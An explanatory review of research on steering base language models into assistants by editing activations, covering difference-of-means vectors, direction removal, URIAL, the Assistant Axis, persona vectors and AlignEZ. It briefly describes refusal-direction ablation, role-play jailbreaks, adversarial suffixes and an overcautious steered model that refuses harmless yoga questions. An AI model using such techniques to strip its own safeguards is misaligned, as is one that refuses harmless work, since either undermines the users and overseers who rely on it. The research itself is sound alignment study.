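# Can editing a base language model's activations, without fine-tuning, turn it into an aligned assistant?

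## What would it mean to make an assistant by editing activations alone?

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It produces text by picking a token, appending it and repeating the process. Developers build chat assistants in two phases. Pretraining yields a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant by adjusting its weights, the billions of stored numbers that determine what the network computes.

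Activation editing, which most researchers call steering, changes the intermediate numbers (activations) that a network computes on its way to a prediction, while leaving its weights alone. Researchers have used it to shift a model's tone, truthfulness or willingness to refuse. Whether it could do everything post-training does is a harder question. The answer matters for more than cost, because if adding a few numbers were enough, most of the assistant must already have been in the base model.

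### One prompt, two models

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives two models the same unfinished sentence, "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, names George W. Bush, moves on to that year's governor of Florida and John McCain's Senate seat, and then drifts into an executive order, a treaty on plant varieties and calendar facts about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by post-training that base model, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms, and stops.

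Both models produce the right name. The base model is working as trained when it runs on, since many web pages do the same. It was trained to predict the next token in text from the web, books and code, and that objective doesn't favour answering over rambling. According to *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026), this training often uses 5 to 50 trillion tokens.

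Post-training supplies the preference, usually in three stages. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on example conversations with the same next-token loss as in pretraining, but apply it only to the assistant's tokens so that the model learns to write responses and not user queries. They also wrap every conversation in a chat template, which uses special tokens to mark who is speaking and where a turn ends. The finished model emits the end-of-turn token when its answer is complete, and the software then stops generating text. In preference tuning, people or other models compare pairs of responses, and the training pushes the model toward the preferred kind, with a penalty for changing too much from its starting point. The last stage is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics or code with tests. Tülu 3 was trained on roughly a million instruction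 examples, a million preference comparisons and ten thousand checkable prompts.

All three stages use gradient descent, which computes how a small change in each weight would alter a score of the model's outputs, adjusts the weights to improve that score, and repeats. Editing activations alone would have to produce an assistant without this process.

### What there is to edit

For each token position the network keeps a running vector, the residual stream, with a few thousand coordinates in a mid-sized model. It starts as the token's embedding. Each layer then reads the vector and adds to it twice: an attention step brings in information from earlier positions, and a small feed-forward network (the MLP) processes each position separately. With h for the vector at the start of a layer:

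h̃ = h + Attn(h), and then h_next = h̃ + MLP(h̃)

After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into next-token probabilities. Because layers only add to the residual stream, a change at layer 15 reaches every later layer, and it also reaches later tokens through attention.

The simplest edit adds a fixed steering vector v, with a coefficient α for its strength:

h ← h + αv

Values of the steering strength α from different studies are rarely comparable. *Steering Awareness* (2025) does not rescale its vectors, so α = 1 adds the average difference between the activations for two kinds of text. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) measures strength in standard deviations along the chosen direction, and adds the vector to the outputs of selected attention heads instead of the whole residual stream. Edits also vary in location, and may act at one layer or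 all of them, and on every token or only the last token of the prompt.

Another edit removes a direction. If r̂ is a vector of length 1, the dot product r̂·h measures how far h extends along it, and subtracting that component erases it:

h ← h − (r̂·h) r̂

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, remove the direction at every layer and position, which prevents later layers from adding it back. *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025) instead edits a single layer and adds an adjustable multiple of the projection to the activation. A coefficient of −1 removes the component fully, and other values can weaken or amplify it.

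Activation patching replaces the vector outright:

h ← h′

where h′ comes from another run, either of the same model on a different prompt or of a different model. Patching between models makes sense only where their coordinates correspond, as they roughly do between a base model and its own post-trained descendant. It also moves far more information than a steering vector does, since the replacement differs at every token. Researchers developed it mainly to find out which parts of a network matter for a behaviour.

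### A steering vector by hand

Suppose a toy model has a residual stream with two coordinates. Three questions each appear in two versions, one followed by a direct answer and one followed by forum chatter. The activations at the last token are:

| Question | Direct answer | Chatter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 5) | (1, 3) | (3, 2) |
| B | (6, 5) | (3, 1) | (3, 4) |
| C | (5, 8) | (2, 2) | (3, 6) |
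| Mean | (5, 6) | (2, 2) | (3, 4) |

The difference-of-means vector is v = (3, 4), with length 5. Adding it moves the chatter activation for question B exactly to its counterpart, (6, 5). For A and C it misses by 2 in the second coordinate, in opposite directions. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) proves that, of all constant vectors, the mean of the paired differences minimises the average squared distance between the shifted negative examples and the positive ones. The proof covers only distance in activation space, so it doesn't guarantee better behaviour.

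Some methods instead use the direction along which the differences vary most (their first principal component). In the toy example, the differences vary only in the second coordinate, so these methods return (0, 1) and miss the shift of 3 that all the pairs share. Im and Li found the same weakness in a Llama chat model, where the mean beat the principal-component methods on all seven behaviours they tested.

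Suppose a new activation is h = (2, 1). With α = 1 it moves to (5, 5), close to the direct answers. With α = 3 it moves to (11, 13), and the later layers have to work with an input unlike any the six texts produced. Steering too strongly usually causes this problem.

Removing the direction means subtracting h's component along the unit vector r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). That component is 2, and subtracting it leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose component along r̂ is zero. The average component is 2.8 for chatter texts and 7.8 for direct answers, so removal leaves the activation beyond the chatter average rather than at a neutral midpoint.

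The vector v contains everything that differs between the two sets of texts, so if the direct answers are also longer or more formal, v represents length and formality as well as answering.

### Where the information comes from

Two conditions make the question strict. First, the method cannot use gradient descent on desired outputs to adjust the weights or an added vector. Second, the prompt cannot contain example conversations, because a base model can pick up a pattern from a few examples, and the assistant behavior would then come from the examples rather than the edits.

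*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) sorts steering methods by technique: differences between activations, optimisation, and dictionaries of features. Sorting them by where the information in the edit comes from is more useful for testing these conditions.

Researchers can derive an edit from the base model's own activations, recorded while it processes contrasting texts. People may write these texts, or the model may generate them. In *Is Free Self-Alignment Possible?* (2024), the base model generates noisy pairs of better and worse responses, and the method uses no fine-tuning.

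An edit can also use a post-trained model's activations, either by patching them into the base model or by extracting a vector from them and adding it to the base model. The edit itself involves no gradient steps, but it depends on the full post-training that produced those activations. Success would show that a small edit can capture the results of post-training, but not whether anyone could have found that edit without the training.

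Finally, gradient descent on desired outputs can find the vector while all the weights stay frozen. *Post-training is not necessary for consistent assistant behavior from base models*, a LessWrong post, reports this for Qwen3-4B-Base with one vector per layer, which amounts to about 92,000 trained numbers and some four billion frozen ones. Although so few numbers are trained, this is still training, and it uses the same sort of conversation data as supervised fine-tuning.

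Only edits built from the base model's own activations meet both conditions in full. Even there the border needs some care.

Sparse autoencoders are an awkward case because they are trained by gradient descent. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, many of which people can name ("French text", "apology"). Its loss rewards only accurate reconstruction with few active directions, so the training doesn't use desired responses. An autoencoder trained on a base model's activations therefore meets the conditions, while one trained on a post-trained model's activations brings in information from that model.

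Choosing settings also brings in information from the model's outputs, but less of it. Arditi and colleagues test candidate vectors from many layers and positions on validation prompts and keep the one that works best, and Im and Li choose among six strengths in the same way. One choice among six strengths and 32 layers has 192 possible results, so it carries less than 8 bits of information. A strict reader could still object if someone hand-picked hundreds of dictionary features by watching the responses.

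The other awkward case is the bias term. Many networks compute a layer's output as Wa + b, where a is an internal activation, W a weight matrix and b a constant vector, the bias. Adding αv to that output at every position has the same effect as changing the bias to b + αv. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2025) describes its trained vectors this way and relates them to BitFit, a fine-tuning method that trains only the biases. The match is looser for biases deeper inside a layer. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) shows that gradient descent can move an added vector in any direction of the residual stream, whereas the gradient for an inner bias first passes through the layer's frozen components.

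Removing a direction also has a weight equivalent. Arditi and colleagues get identical behaviour by removing the direction from every matrix that writes to the residual stream. Since anyone could build these edits into the weights afterwards, the condition should be about how the edit's values were obtained rather than whether the weights change.

### What the edited model has to show

Fluent answers to a few questions would not settle much, because each thing an assistant does has a cheap imitation.

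| What an assistant does | What can pass for it |
|---|---|
| Follows instructions, including those on format and length | Plausible text on the same topic |
| Ends its turn when the answer is complete | Stopping at once, or a script that cuts the text at the next user line |
| Keeps a consistent identity as an AI system | One correct reply to "who are you?", then a story about its childhood |
| Refuses harmful requests and helps with the rest | Refusing everything |
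| Answers honestly | Declining to comment |
| Stays in role through long conversations | Good first replies |
| Holds its position under pressure | Good behaviour toward polite users |

Several of the imitations have appeared in experiments. When Arditi and colleagues added a refusal direction to a chat model, it refused to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. Their refusal score is based on stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", which a base model may write in a short story without refusing anything, so they also use a separate classifier to check whether the content is harmful. For honesty, Li and colleagues report the product of a truthfulness score and an informativeness score, so a model that always replies "I have no comment" gets zero even though it makes no false statements.

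Tests often cover only some of the behaviors in the table. The LessWrong post graded instruction following, helpfulness, coherence and turn ending, but not refusal, honesty or behavior under pressure. With one of its better vectors, conversations typically lasted six to eight exchanges before the model began writing the user's turns as well.

Pressure includes insistence, role-play framings and adversarial suffixes, which are strings of characters that an attacker optimises until the model complies. It would be unfair to expect a model to resist all such pressure. In one standard test, Llama 2 7B Chat complied with none of the harmful requests when they were made plainly, but with 34.5% of them when attackers tailored a suffix to each request.

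### What to compare it with

The obvious comparison is with the unedited base model, which has to receive exactly the same input. A chat template is already a hint about what kind of text comes next, so some of the apparent effect of an edit may come from the template.

Researchers can easily forget to compare a steering vector with a random vector of the same length at the same layer. Any large change to the activations alters a model's output, sometimes in ways that a grader likes, so a direction's label is justified only if the direction outperforms a random one. Random vectors also provide a baseline for damage. In *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2024), random vectors leave coherence unchanged at low strength and then reduce it gradually, so an edit that makes the text incoherent at a much lower strength has a problem that its size alone doesn't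 explain.

The simplest alternative to editing activations is a prompt of a line or two stating that what follows is a conversation with a helpful AI assistant, with no sample exchanges. If the prompt works as well as the edit, the edit may still be of scientific interest, but it isn't needed to make the assistant.

The post-trained model marks the other end of the scale, and it should be trained from the same base model, as Tülu 3 405B was from Llama 3.1 405B. The informative figure is the share of the gap that the edit closes, which is the edited model's gain over the base model divided by the post-trained model's gain. Ostermann and colleagues observe that most steering studies compare methods with one another or with prompting, and seldom with fine-tuning, so this figure is often missing.

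## How much of the assistant is already in the base model?

A steering vector holds only a few thousand numbers, so editing is more likely to work if pretraining already brings a model close to being an assistant. Researchers have studied how close it comes by eliciting assistant behaviour from base models without fine-tuning and by looking for the assistant's traits in base models' activations.

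### Three examples in the prompt

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, tested which of a post-trained model's words its base model would also have chosen. They had Llama 2 7B Chat answer 1,000 instructions, always taking its most probable next token. At each position in each answer, they gave the base model the question and the answer up to that point, and recorded how highly the base model ranked the chat model's next token.

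The aligned model's token was the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The tokens outside the top three mostly related to tone, such as "Thank", "However" and "Here", or caution, such as "sorry" and "cannot". In one answer, the key word, "Chihuahua", and the breed's weight and length were all the base model's first choices. The two models differed most in the first few tokens of an answer. Two other pairs of 7B models showed similar results.

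These figures make the base model look better than it is, because it never had to write an answer itself. At every step it continued text that the chat model had written, and a good opening makes the next token much easier to predict. In a 200-token answer, the base model would have preferred a different token in about 45 places (the remaining 22.3%), and on its own it would have had to continue from those choices. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) compare this with chess in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*. A weak engine may agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, but it can still be very hard to work out which of the other moves to change.

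Lin and colleagues then tried to supply the missing style through the prompt. Their method, URIAL, puts about 1,000 tokens before every question. These tokens contain a description of a helpful, honest assistant, adapted from Llama 2 Chat's instructions, and three fixed questions with answers. The questions ask about renewable energy, how a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights, and the best way to torture a friend who stole money. The answers imitate ChatGPT's style, with a friendly opening, a numbered list where it fits and a short summary. The answer to the torture question explains what is wrong with the idea and suggests better options.

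GPT-4 graded the replies to 800 ordinary instructions on five qualities, and ChatGPT graded the replies to 200 harmful ones on safety. The averages, on a scale from 1 to 5, were:

| Base model | Chat-style template only | URIAL | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

Much of the improvement came from the style of the examples. When the examples had plain, short answers, Llama 2 7B averaged only 3.18. The model's safety score rose from 1.57 with the template to 4.29 with URIAL, and to 4.97 with eight examples in the prompt.

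The result held up less well on other models. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) compared URIAL with the developers' own post-trained models on MT-Bench, a test with two-turn questions. On the first turn URIAL was competitive, but it matched the post-trained model only for Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, both of which Lin and colleagues had used. On the second turn it did significantly worse, possibly because each of its examples contains only one exchange. Lin and colleagues still recommend fine-tuning for coding, mathematics and agents.

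URIAL doesn't change the weights, and its examples change the activations only as any text does when a model reads it. It also breaks the rule against example conversations, since its three answers demonstrate what an assistant's reply looks like. But it shows that a base model can take on the role of an assistant, at least for one turn, from very little evidence.

### Three rules on the output

Hewitt and colleagues did without the examples. They wrote three rules by hand, which give each candidate token a score, and used the scores to rescale the base model's probabilities:

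p(w | x) = p_base(w | x) · exp(r(w, x)) / Z(x)

Here x is the text so far, w is a candidate token, r(w, x) is the sum of its scores under the rules, and Z(x) is the number that rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. Before rescaling, a score of +1 multiplies a token's probability by about 2.7, and a score of −5 divides it by about 150.

- The token that ends the response gains a score of 15 × (response length) / 250, so stopping becomes steadily more likely.
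- Fifteen vocabulary entries get fixed scores. "I" loses 5 and "should" loses 6, because the base model tended to use them in mistaken refusals. The left angle bracket loses 4, because the base model otherwise repeats the template's markers. Formatting symbols and the exclamation mark gain 1.
- Every token that has already appeared in the response loses 1.5.

If the base model gave the end token a constant probability of 0.1%, the first rule alone would raise it to 2% after 50 tokens, 29% after 100 and 89% after 150.

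A language model then compared the results head-to-head with responses from the same base model after supervised fine-tuning on 1,030 instructions with responses, so a win rate of 50% would mean equal quality. Hewitt and colleagues also fine-tuned the base models Llama 2 7B and OLMo 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, on deliberately unsuitable data to see how much training it takes to produce instruction following.

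| Change to the base model | Win rate, Llama 2 7B | Win rate, OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Three rules | 24.4% | – |
| Fine-tuning on chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |
| Fine-tuning on poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Fine-tuning on school mathematics problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Fine-tuning on responses without their instructions | 43.3% | 43.7% |

The rules close a little under half of the gap to a 50% win rate, although win rates are not a linear scale of quality and the opponent was a lightly trained 7B model. The replies were also uneven. Hewitt and colleagues print three unselected replies and call only one a really good answer.

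The fine-tuned rows don't count as editing, because they use gradient descent on outputs, but they help show what the base model lacks. A model fine-tuned on responses alone, without their instructions, follows instructions almost as well as one trained on both, so the link between question and answer must come from pretraining. Hewitt and colleagues tested this by comparing the probability a model gives to an instruction's own response with the probability it gives to a response written for another instruction. The instruction's own response was more probable 80.4% of the time in the Llama base model and 77.4% in the fine-tuned one. Their explanation is that the base model already prefers the right answer to a wrong one, but gives a higher probability than either to text that isn't an answer.

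The labels in the chat template explain little of this. When Hewitt and colleagues replaced the user and assistant labels with the letters A and B, models trained only on responses still won 41.8% of comparisons.

The rules nearly meet the strict conditions because they use no gradient descent and no examples, though the researchers adjusted the scores while watching results on 56 test instructions. They are not an activation edit, because they act after the network has finished computing. A vector added after the last layer could roughly imitate the fifteen fixed scores, since it shifts each token's score by a nearly constant amount, but it would also disturb the scores of thousands of other tokens. No constant vector at that point could imitate the other two rules, which depend on how long the response is and which tokens it contains. Removing either of those rules hurt performance more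 than removing the fixed scores. The win rate fell to 10.4% without the ending rule and 14.3% without the repetition rule, compared with 16.3% without the fixed scores. A vector at an earlier layer would have to work indirectly, by strengthening whatever the base model already computes about whether a text is complete.

### The assistant as a direction

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction representing the assistant in the residual stream of post-trained models, then added it to the activations of base models.

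They drew up a list of 275 characters with the help of Claude Sonnet 4, from consultants to ghosts, and had it write five system prompts that tell a model to play each one. The post-trained model answered 240 questions under each prompt, which made 1,200 answers per character. Another model judged whether each answer really played the part, and the researchers discarded those that didn't. Averaging the residual stream over all the response tokens that remained gave one vector per character. The researchers also recorded answers to the same questions with a neutral system prompt or none, and the average of those represents the default assistant. At each layer, the Assistant Axis is a difference of means:

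axis = (average activation as the default assistant) − (average of the vectors for fully played characters)

In post-trained models, this direction affects how easily the model stops describing itself as an AI. When Qwen 3 32B is asked to play an economist and then asked where it came from, it normally answers that Alibaba developed it. When steered away from the assistant end, it said it was born in São Paulo. Steering towards the assistant end reduced harmful answers to jailbreaks that ask the model to play a villain.

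Post-training seems to hold models at the assistant end rather loosely. In simulated conversations about emotional troubles or the model's own nature, the activations drifted towards the other end even though the user wasn't trying to trick the model. Lu and colleagues countered this with an edit that acts only when needed:

h ← h − v · min(v·h − τ, 0)

If the activation's component along the axis v is below the floor τ, the edit raises it to τ; otherwise it changes nothing. Applying the edit at 8 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 in Llama 3.3 70B cut harmful answers to the role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of general ability.

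The researchers extracted the axis from post-trained Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the activations of the corresponding base models. They had the base models continue two openings, "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", because a base model doesn't take turns and asking it who it is would be of little use. They collected 400 continuations of each opening at every steering strength, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarised the continuations and sorted them into categories.

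With more steering, more of the speakers had supportive professional jobs, such as therapist or consultant, and far fewer had a religious or spiritual purpose. They more often described themselves as friendly, kind or helpful. Gemma's speakers became less outgoing and less anxious, and Llama's became less creative and curious. The vector came from models that call themselves AI systems, but in the base models it brought out helpful people. Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis mostly inherits human characters from pretraining, and that post-training adds other associations, including being an AI.

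The openings themselves make that outcome more likely. People write "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as" in job applications and profiles, so a base model will tend to continue them as a person whatever the vector does. The test also covers only self-description. It doesn't show whether the steered base model would answer a question, stop when the answer is complete or refuse a harmful request, or whether the direction existed before post-training.

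The researchers also gave the base version of Gemma 2 27B the answers that its post-trained version had written in character, and recomputed the character vectors from the base model's activations. For each character, the two models' vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. This similarity is probably inflated, because activations in one layer usually share a large common component. For example, the vectors (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9998, but they point in opposite directions once their average is subtracted.

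The main directions along which characters differ give a fairer test, since the researchers subtracted the average before computing them. For the top three, the cosines between base and post-trained Gemma were 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83, and in both models the default assistant lay at one end of the first. So when the base model reads the words of an assistant and a bard, it represents the difference between them much as the post-trained model does. But reading an assistant's words is easier than producing them unprompted, and some abilities seem to arrive with post-training. For example, *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) reports that some post-trained models can recognise their own writing out of context, while base models cannot.

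### When character traits appear

If the assistant draws on characters that the model learned in pretraining, their traits should become usable before post-training begins. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) studied when this happens in OLMo 3 7B, using 17 copies of the model that its developers saved during pretraining. They tested four traits: evil, sycophancy (agreeing with someone whether or not they are right), impoliteness and humour.

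The usual way to extract such vectors is to tell a chat model how to behave, which doesn't work on a base model. The researchers instead described a character called Alex, who for the evil trait "operates with intent to cause harm", and had the model continue a situation such as Alex finding a neighbour's lost wallet. For each trait they used 20 situations and five phrasings of the description, and they wrote opposite descriptions for contrast. A judge model scored each continuation from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers kept only those that passed on both. The persona vector v is the average activation over the passing continuations with the trait, minus the average over those with its opposite. To steer, they added it at one layer:

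h ← h + c · μ · v / ‖v‖

Here ‖v‖ is the length of v, and μ is the average length of an activation at that layer. With c = 0.1, the added vector is a tenth as long as a typical activation. Scaling by μ makes strengths comparable between early and late copies of the model.

The earliest saved copy of the model that yielded working steering vectors came 0.22% of the way through pretraining. The traits may well form earlier, since the method needs a model that can already write coherent text. The traits also developed at different speeds. Steering towards evil reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while steering towards humour barely worked even at the end of pretraining.

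The effects are moderate. In one comparison, steering raised the average evil score from 1.5 to about 12.7 out of 100, and scores varied widely between continuations.

Surprisingly, vectors from early in pretraining also steered the finished, post-trained model, even though the directions changed a lot during the rest of pretraining. The earliest vectors had a cosine of about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining, though two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. During post-training, supervised fine-tuning weakened steering towards impoliteness, and preference tuning weakened steering towards evil and sycophancy. Most of these results also held in Apertus 8B, a multilingual open model whose earliest saved copy comes 1.4% of the way through pretraining. The exception was evil, for which vectors from before 13 trillion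 tokens had almost no effect on the post-trained model.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues read their results as support for the persona selection model, the hypothesis that pretraining teaches a model many characters and post-training picks one. Their evidence for the claim about pretraining is strong. But none of the four traits amounts to the assistant character, and a vector that makes Alex crueller doesn't show that there is also a vector for answering a question and then stopping.

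### How untouched is a base model?

So far, "base" has meant a model trained only on ordinary text. Many recent base models were also trained on other data, so finding an assistant in them before post-training is much less surprising.

Qwen2, which Alibaba released in 2024, is a clear case of a base model that had already received part of what supervised fine-tuning normally provides. The Qwen2 Technical Report describes adding "high-quality multi-task instruction data" to pretraining to improve instruction following, and using existing Qwen models to generate some of the pretraining text. An edit that turned the Qwen2 base model into an assistant might be drawing on that training, so it would be weak evidence about models that never had it. The same doubt applies to the LessWrong experiment with trained vectors, which used Qwen3-4B-Base, a later model in the series.

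Chat data can also enter pretraining by accident, because web pages collected after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 include copies of its conversations. Filtering also changes the pretraining data. Google removed some unsafe text from the data for Gemma 2, one of the two models in the base-model test of the Assistant Axis, which may have left the model with fewer unpleasant characters before any steering began.

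Older and better documented models provide a partial check. Lin and colleagues state that their Llama 2 and Mistral base models had no instruction data, but Hewitt and colleagues point out that nobody outside Meta can be sure about Llama 2. They therefore added OLMo 7B, whose developers had not intentionally put any instruction data into its pretraining. Using both models partly makes up for the uncertainty about each. Meta gives September 2022 as the cutoff for Llama 2's pretraining data, which rules out ChatGPT transcripts but not deliberate additions of instruction data. OLMo's data has no deliberate additions but could include ChatGPT transcripts.

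Training on responses alone worked about equally well on both models. The OLMo base model preferred the right response to a random one 74.5% of the time, compared with 74.3% after fine-tuning. Even Llama 1, whose pretraining data predate ChatGPT's release, refuses some harmful requests. The ability to match answers to questions therefore doesn't seem to depend on chat data. The evidence is thinner for assistant behaviour without any training, because Hewitt and colleagues report the three rules only for Llama 2.

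Chatbot transcripts are harder to rule out as an explanation for the internal evidence. Lu and colleagues steered base models from 2024, late enough for ChatGPT transcripts to have reached the training data, so their test can't show whether the models learned their characters from ordinary human writing or from chatbots. The evil vector started to work in early checkpoints of OLMo 3, which had trained on only a small fraction of their data, so a large amount of chat data is an unlikely explanation there. A comparable test for the assistant would extract its direction from such early checkpoints, or from a model whose pretraining text contains no chat data.

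## Can vectors extracted from the base model itself make it an assistant?

The strict test allows only edits computed from the base model's own activations. Researchers have several methods for computing such edits, but they have mostly used them to shift one trait in a model that is already an assistant. AlignEZ, a method from the University of Wisconsin-Madison, comes closer to turning a base model into an assistant. It has the base model write its own contrasting examples and aims to improve its answers in general. Its developers compared it with two older methods, which need labelled answers.

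### Two recipes that start from labels

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, use multiple-choice questions in which one answer shows a chosen behaviour and the other shows its opposite. One question asks the model whether it consents to a change that would make it speak in more slang. The answer "Yes" counts as corrigible, meaning willing to accept correction. The researchers append the letter of one answer to the question, run the model and record the residual stream at that letter, then repeat the run with the other letter. For N questions, the vector at a given layer is:

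v = (1/N) Σ [h(question, letter for the behaviour) − h(question, letter for its opposite)]

The two prompts in a pair differ by one token, so the topic and wording of the question cancel out. The researchers then add a multiple of v at every position after the user's prompt. In Llama 2 13B Chat, adding v once raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting v lowered it to 0.45. Sycophancy fell slightly, from 0.63 to 0.60, when the vector should have raised it. Larger multiples made the writing worse.

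Li and colleagues designed inference-time intervention (ITI) for cases where a model's activations hold an answer that its output gets wrong. In LLaMA 7B, a base model, simple classifiers that read the activations beat the model's own written answers by 40 percentage points at separating truth from falsehood. The researchers recorded the output of every attention head (each attention step consists of many heads working in parallel) on 5,918 labelled answers to questions about common misconceptions, and fitted one classifier to each head. Many heads did no better than chance, and the best reached 83.3%. ITI changes only the highest-ranked heads:

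z ← z + α σ θ

Here z is the head's output, θ is a direction that separates true answers from false ones, and σ is the standard deviation of the activations along θ. In Alpaca, an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA, ITI raised truthfulness from 32.5% to 65.1%. Li and colleagues don't claim that ITI alone is anywhere near enough to ensure truthful answers.

Both recipes meet the strict conditions when the activations come from a base model. People supply labels, but the labels only sort the activations into positive and negative, and nobody trains the model to produce the labelled answers.

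These edits seem to change a model's tendencies more readily than its abilities. Cui and Chen (2025), in *Painless Activation Steering*, automated the method so that it runs on any labelled dataset. In one variant, the vector is the average activation for the correct answers to questions the model got wrong, minus the average for the answers it chose. Across three post-trained models, the vectors improved accuracy on all 15 tasks about bias, morality, truthfulness and sycophancy, but gave no consistent gain on three tests of knowledge and reasoning. This is mildly encouraging for turning a base model into an assistant, since a base model mainly lacks an assistant's tendencies, not its knowledge. However, the vectors for truthfulness and sycophancy, the strongest in the study, also substantially lowered scores on a general knowledge test.

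### AlignEZ: the base model writes the examples

AlignEZ needs no labels. Adila (2025), in *Alignment, Simplified*, presents it as a way round two costs of ordinary alignment, collecting preference data and using the data to update the weights. The revised method works as follows:

1. The researchers give the base model a question and the start of a sentence about what a good assistant's answer should do, and the model completes the sentence. A matching prompt asks it to pretend to be a bad assistant. For writing tasks, the good assistant is "creative" and the bad one "dull and boring". For harmful requests, they are "responsible and safety-first" and "malicious".
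2. The model answers the question twice, with one of the two descriptions in the prompt each time.
3. The researchers discard pairs in which the two answers are too similar.
4. They record activations for the remaining answers and subtract one from the other within each pair. Singular value decomposition then finds the few directions that account for most of these differences, and those directions span an "alignment subspace".
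5. For each new question, the method selects directions from the subspace and uses them to edit the MLP outputs at five layers.

Write x for an MLP output, a for a harmful direction and b for a helpful one. The edit is:

x′ = x − Σ [(x·a) / (a·a)] a

x″ = x′ + Σ [(x′·b) / (b·b)] b

The first line removes the output's component along each harmful direction, as Arditi and colleagues do with the refusal direction. The second line doubles the component along each helpful direction. If a harmful and a helpful direction are perpendicular, an output with components of 2 along the harmful one and 3 along the helpful one ends up with 0 and 6.

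CAA adds the same vector to every activation, but the size of this edit depends on what the base model has already computed. The second line doesn't change an output that has no component along b, and it doubles a negative component. So the edit can amplify a tendency that the base model shows on a given question, but it can't add one that is absent.

The self-written examples are noisy because a base model often doesn't follow the description it has just produced. Some of the descriptions are also odd. Llama 3.1 8B wrote that a good mathematics answer should "convince the user of your ethics and care for their safety", and that a malicious reply should "demonstrate a commitment to protecting animals from harm". A reward model, a network trained to predict which responses people prefer, scored the helpful answer higher in about 61% of pairs, averaged over four models and four kinds of task.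 Random pairs would give 50%. The lowest figure was 46.4%, for harmful requests with Llama 3.2 3B. Generating more examples didn't help, since both their quality and their variety fell as the number grew.

### How much AlignEZ improved the base models

The main test in *Is Free Self-Alignment Possible?* (revised 2025) applies its editing method, AlignEZ, to four base models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared each edited model's answers with those of the unedited model. The score, called net win, is the percentage of questions the edited model won minus the percentage it lost. AlignEZ averaged +7.2 points and came out ahead in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task. It lost slightly on harmful requests with the 1B model and tied on writing with the 12B model.

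The researchers also built CAA and ITI vectors from human preference data. The results for the two largest models, with the averages for all four, were:

| Base model | Task | AlignEZ | CAA | ITI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Maths and coding | +9.7 | +43.0 | +2.3 |
| | Commonsense reasoning | +12.1 | −11.6 | +14.3 |
| | Writing | +8.7 | +31.0 | +5.7 |
| | Red-teaming (harmful requests) | +9.2 | −1.0 | +8.0 |
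| Mistral-Nemo 12B | Maths and coding | +11.3 | +44.2 | +7.0 |
| | Commonsense reasoning | +17.4 | +9.1 | +1.3 |
| | Writing | 0.0 | +4.2 | +2.8 |
| | Red-teaming (harmful requests) | +1.0 | +1.0 | +8.0 |
| Average of all 16 cases | | +7.2 | +7.4 | +3.6 |

CAA had a slightly higher average than AlignEZ, so the paper's claim that AlignEZ consistently outperforms the other methods is too generous. CAA's results varied much more, though. It left the model worse than before in seven cases, but where it worked it could work far better. Someone with labelled data and time to check each task would sometimes do better with CAA, while AlignEZ rarely does harm and needs no labels.

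Most of the individual figures are too noisy to rank the methods. For example, AlignEZ's 39.0% wins and 29.3% losses on maths and coding with Llama 3.1 8B match 16 wins and 12 losses in 41 questions. That would make the 9.7-point gain a difference of four questions, with a standard error of about 13 points. Over all 16 cases, the standard error falls to between 2 and 3 points, so the average gain is probably real, but the difference between +7.2 and +7.4 is too small to be meaningful.

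A net win also doesn't show how good the winning answers were. The researchers give four examples of improvement with Llama 3.1 8B. In one, a customer buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45. The correct total is $280, but the base model answered $250 and the edited model $380. In another, David has three sisters who each have one brother, and the question is how many brothers David has. The answer is none, because David is the brother. The base model said three, and the edited model said there wasn't enough information to tell.

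The third prompt asked for a sentence of praise in which every word begins with Y. Both models failed, but the edited model stopped after three sentences, while the base model wrote more than thirty, telling the user that they were a great carpenter, a great electrician and a great plumber. The fourth prompt asked for a Twitter thread claiming to prove that global warming is a hoax. The base model wrote one and got stuck repeating the same point, and the edited model declined.

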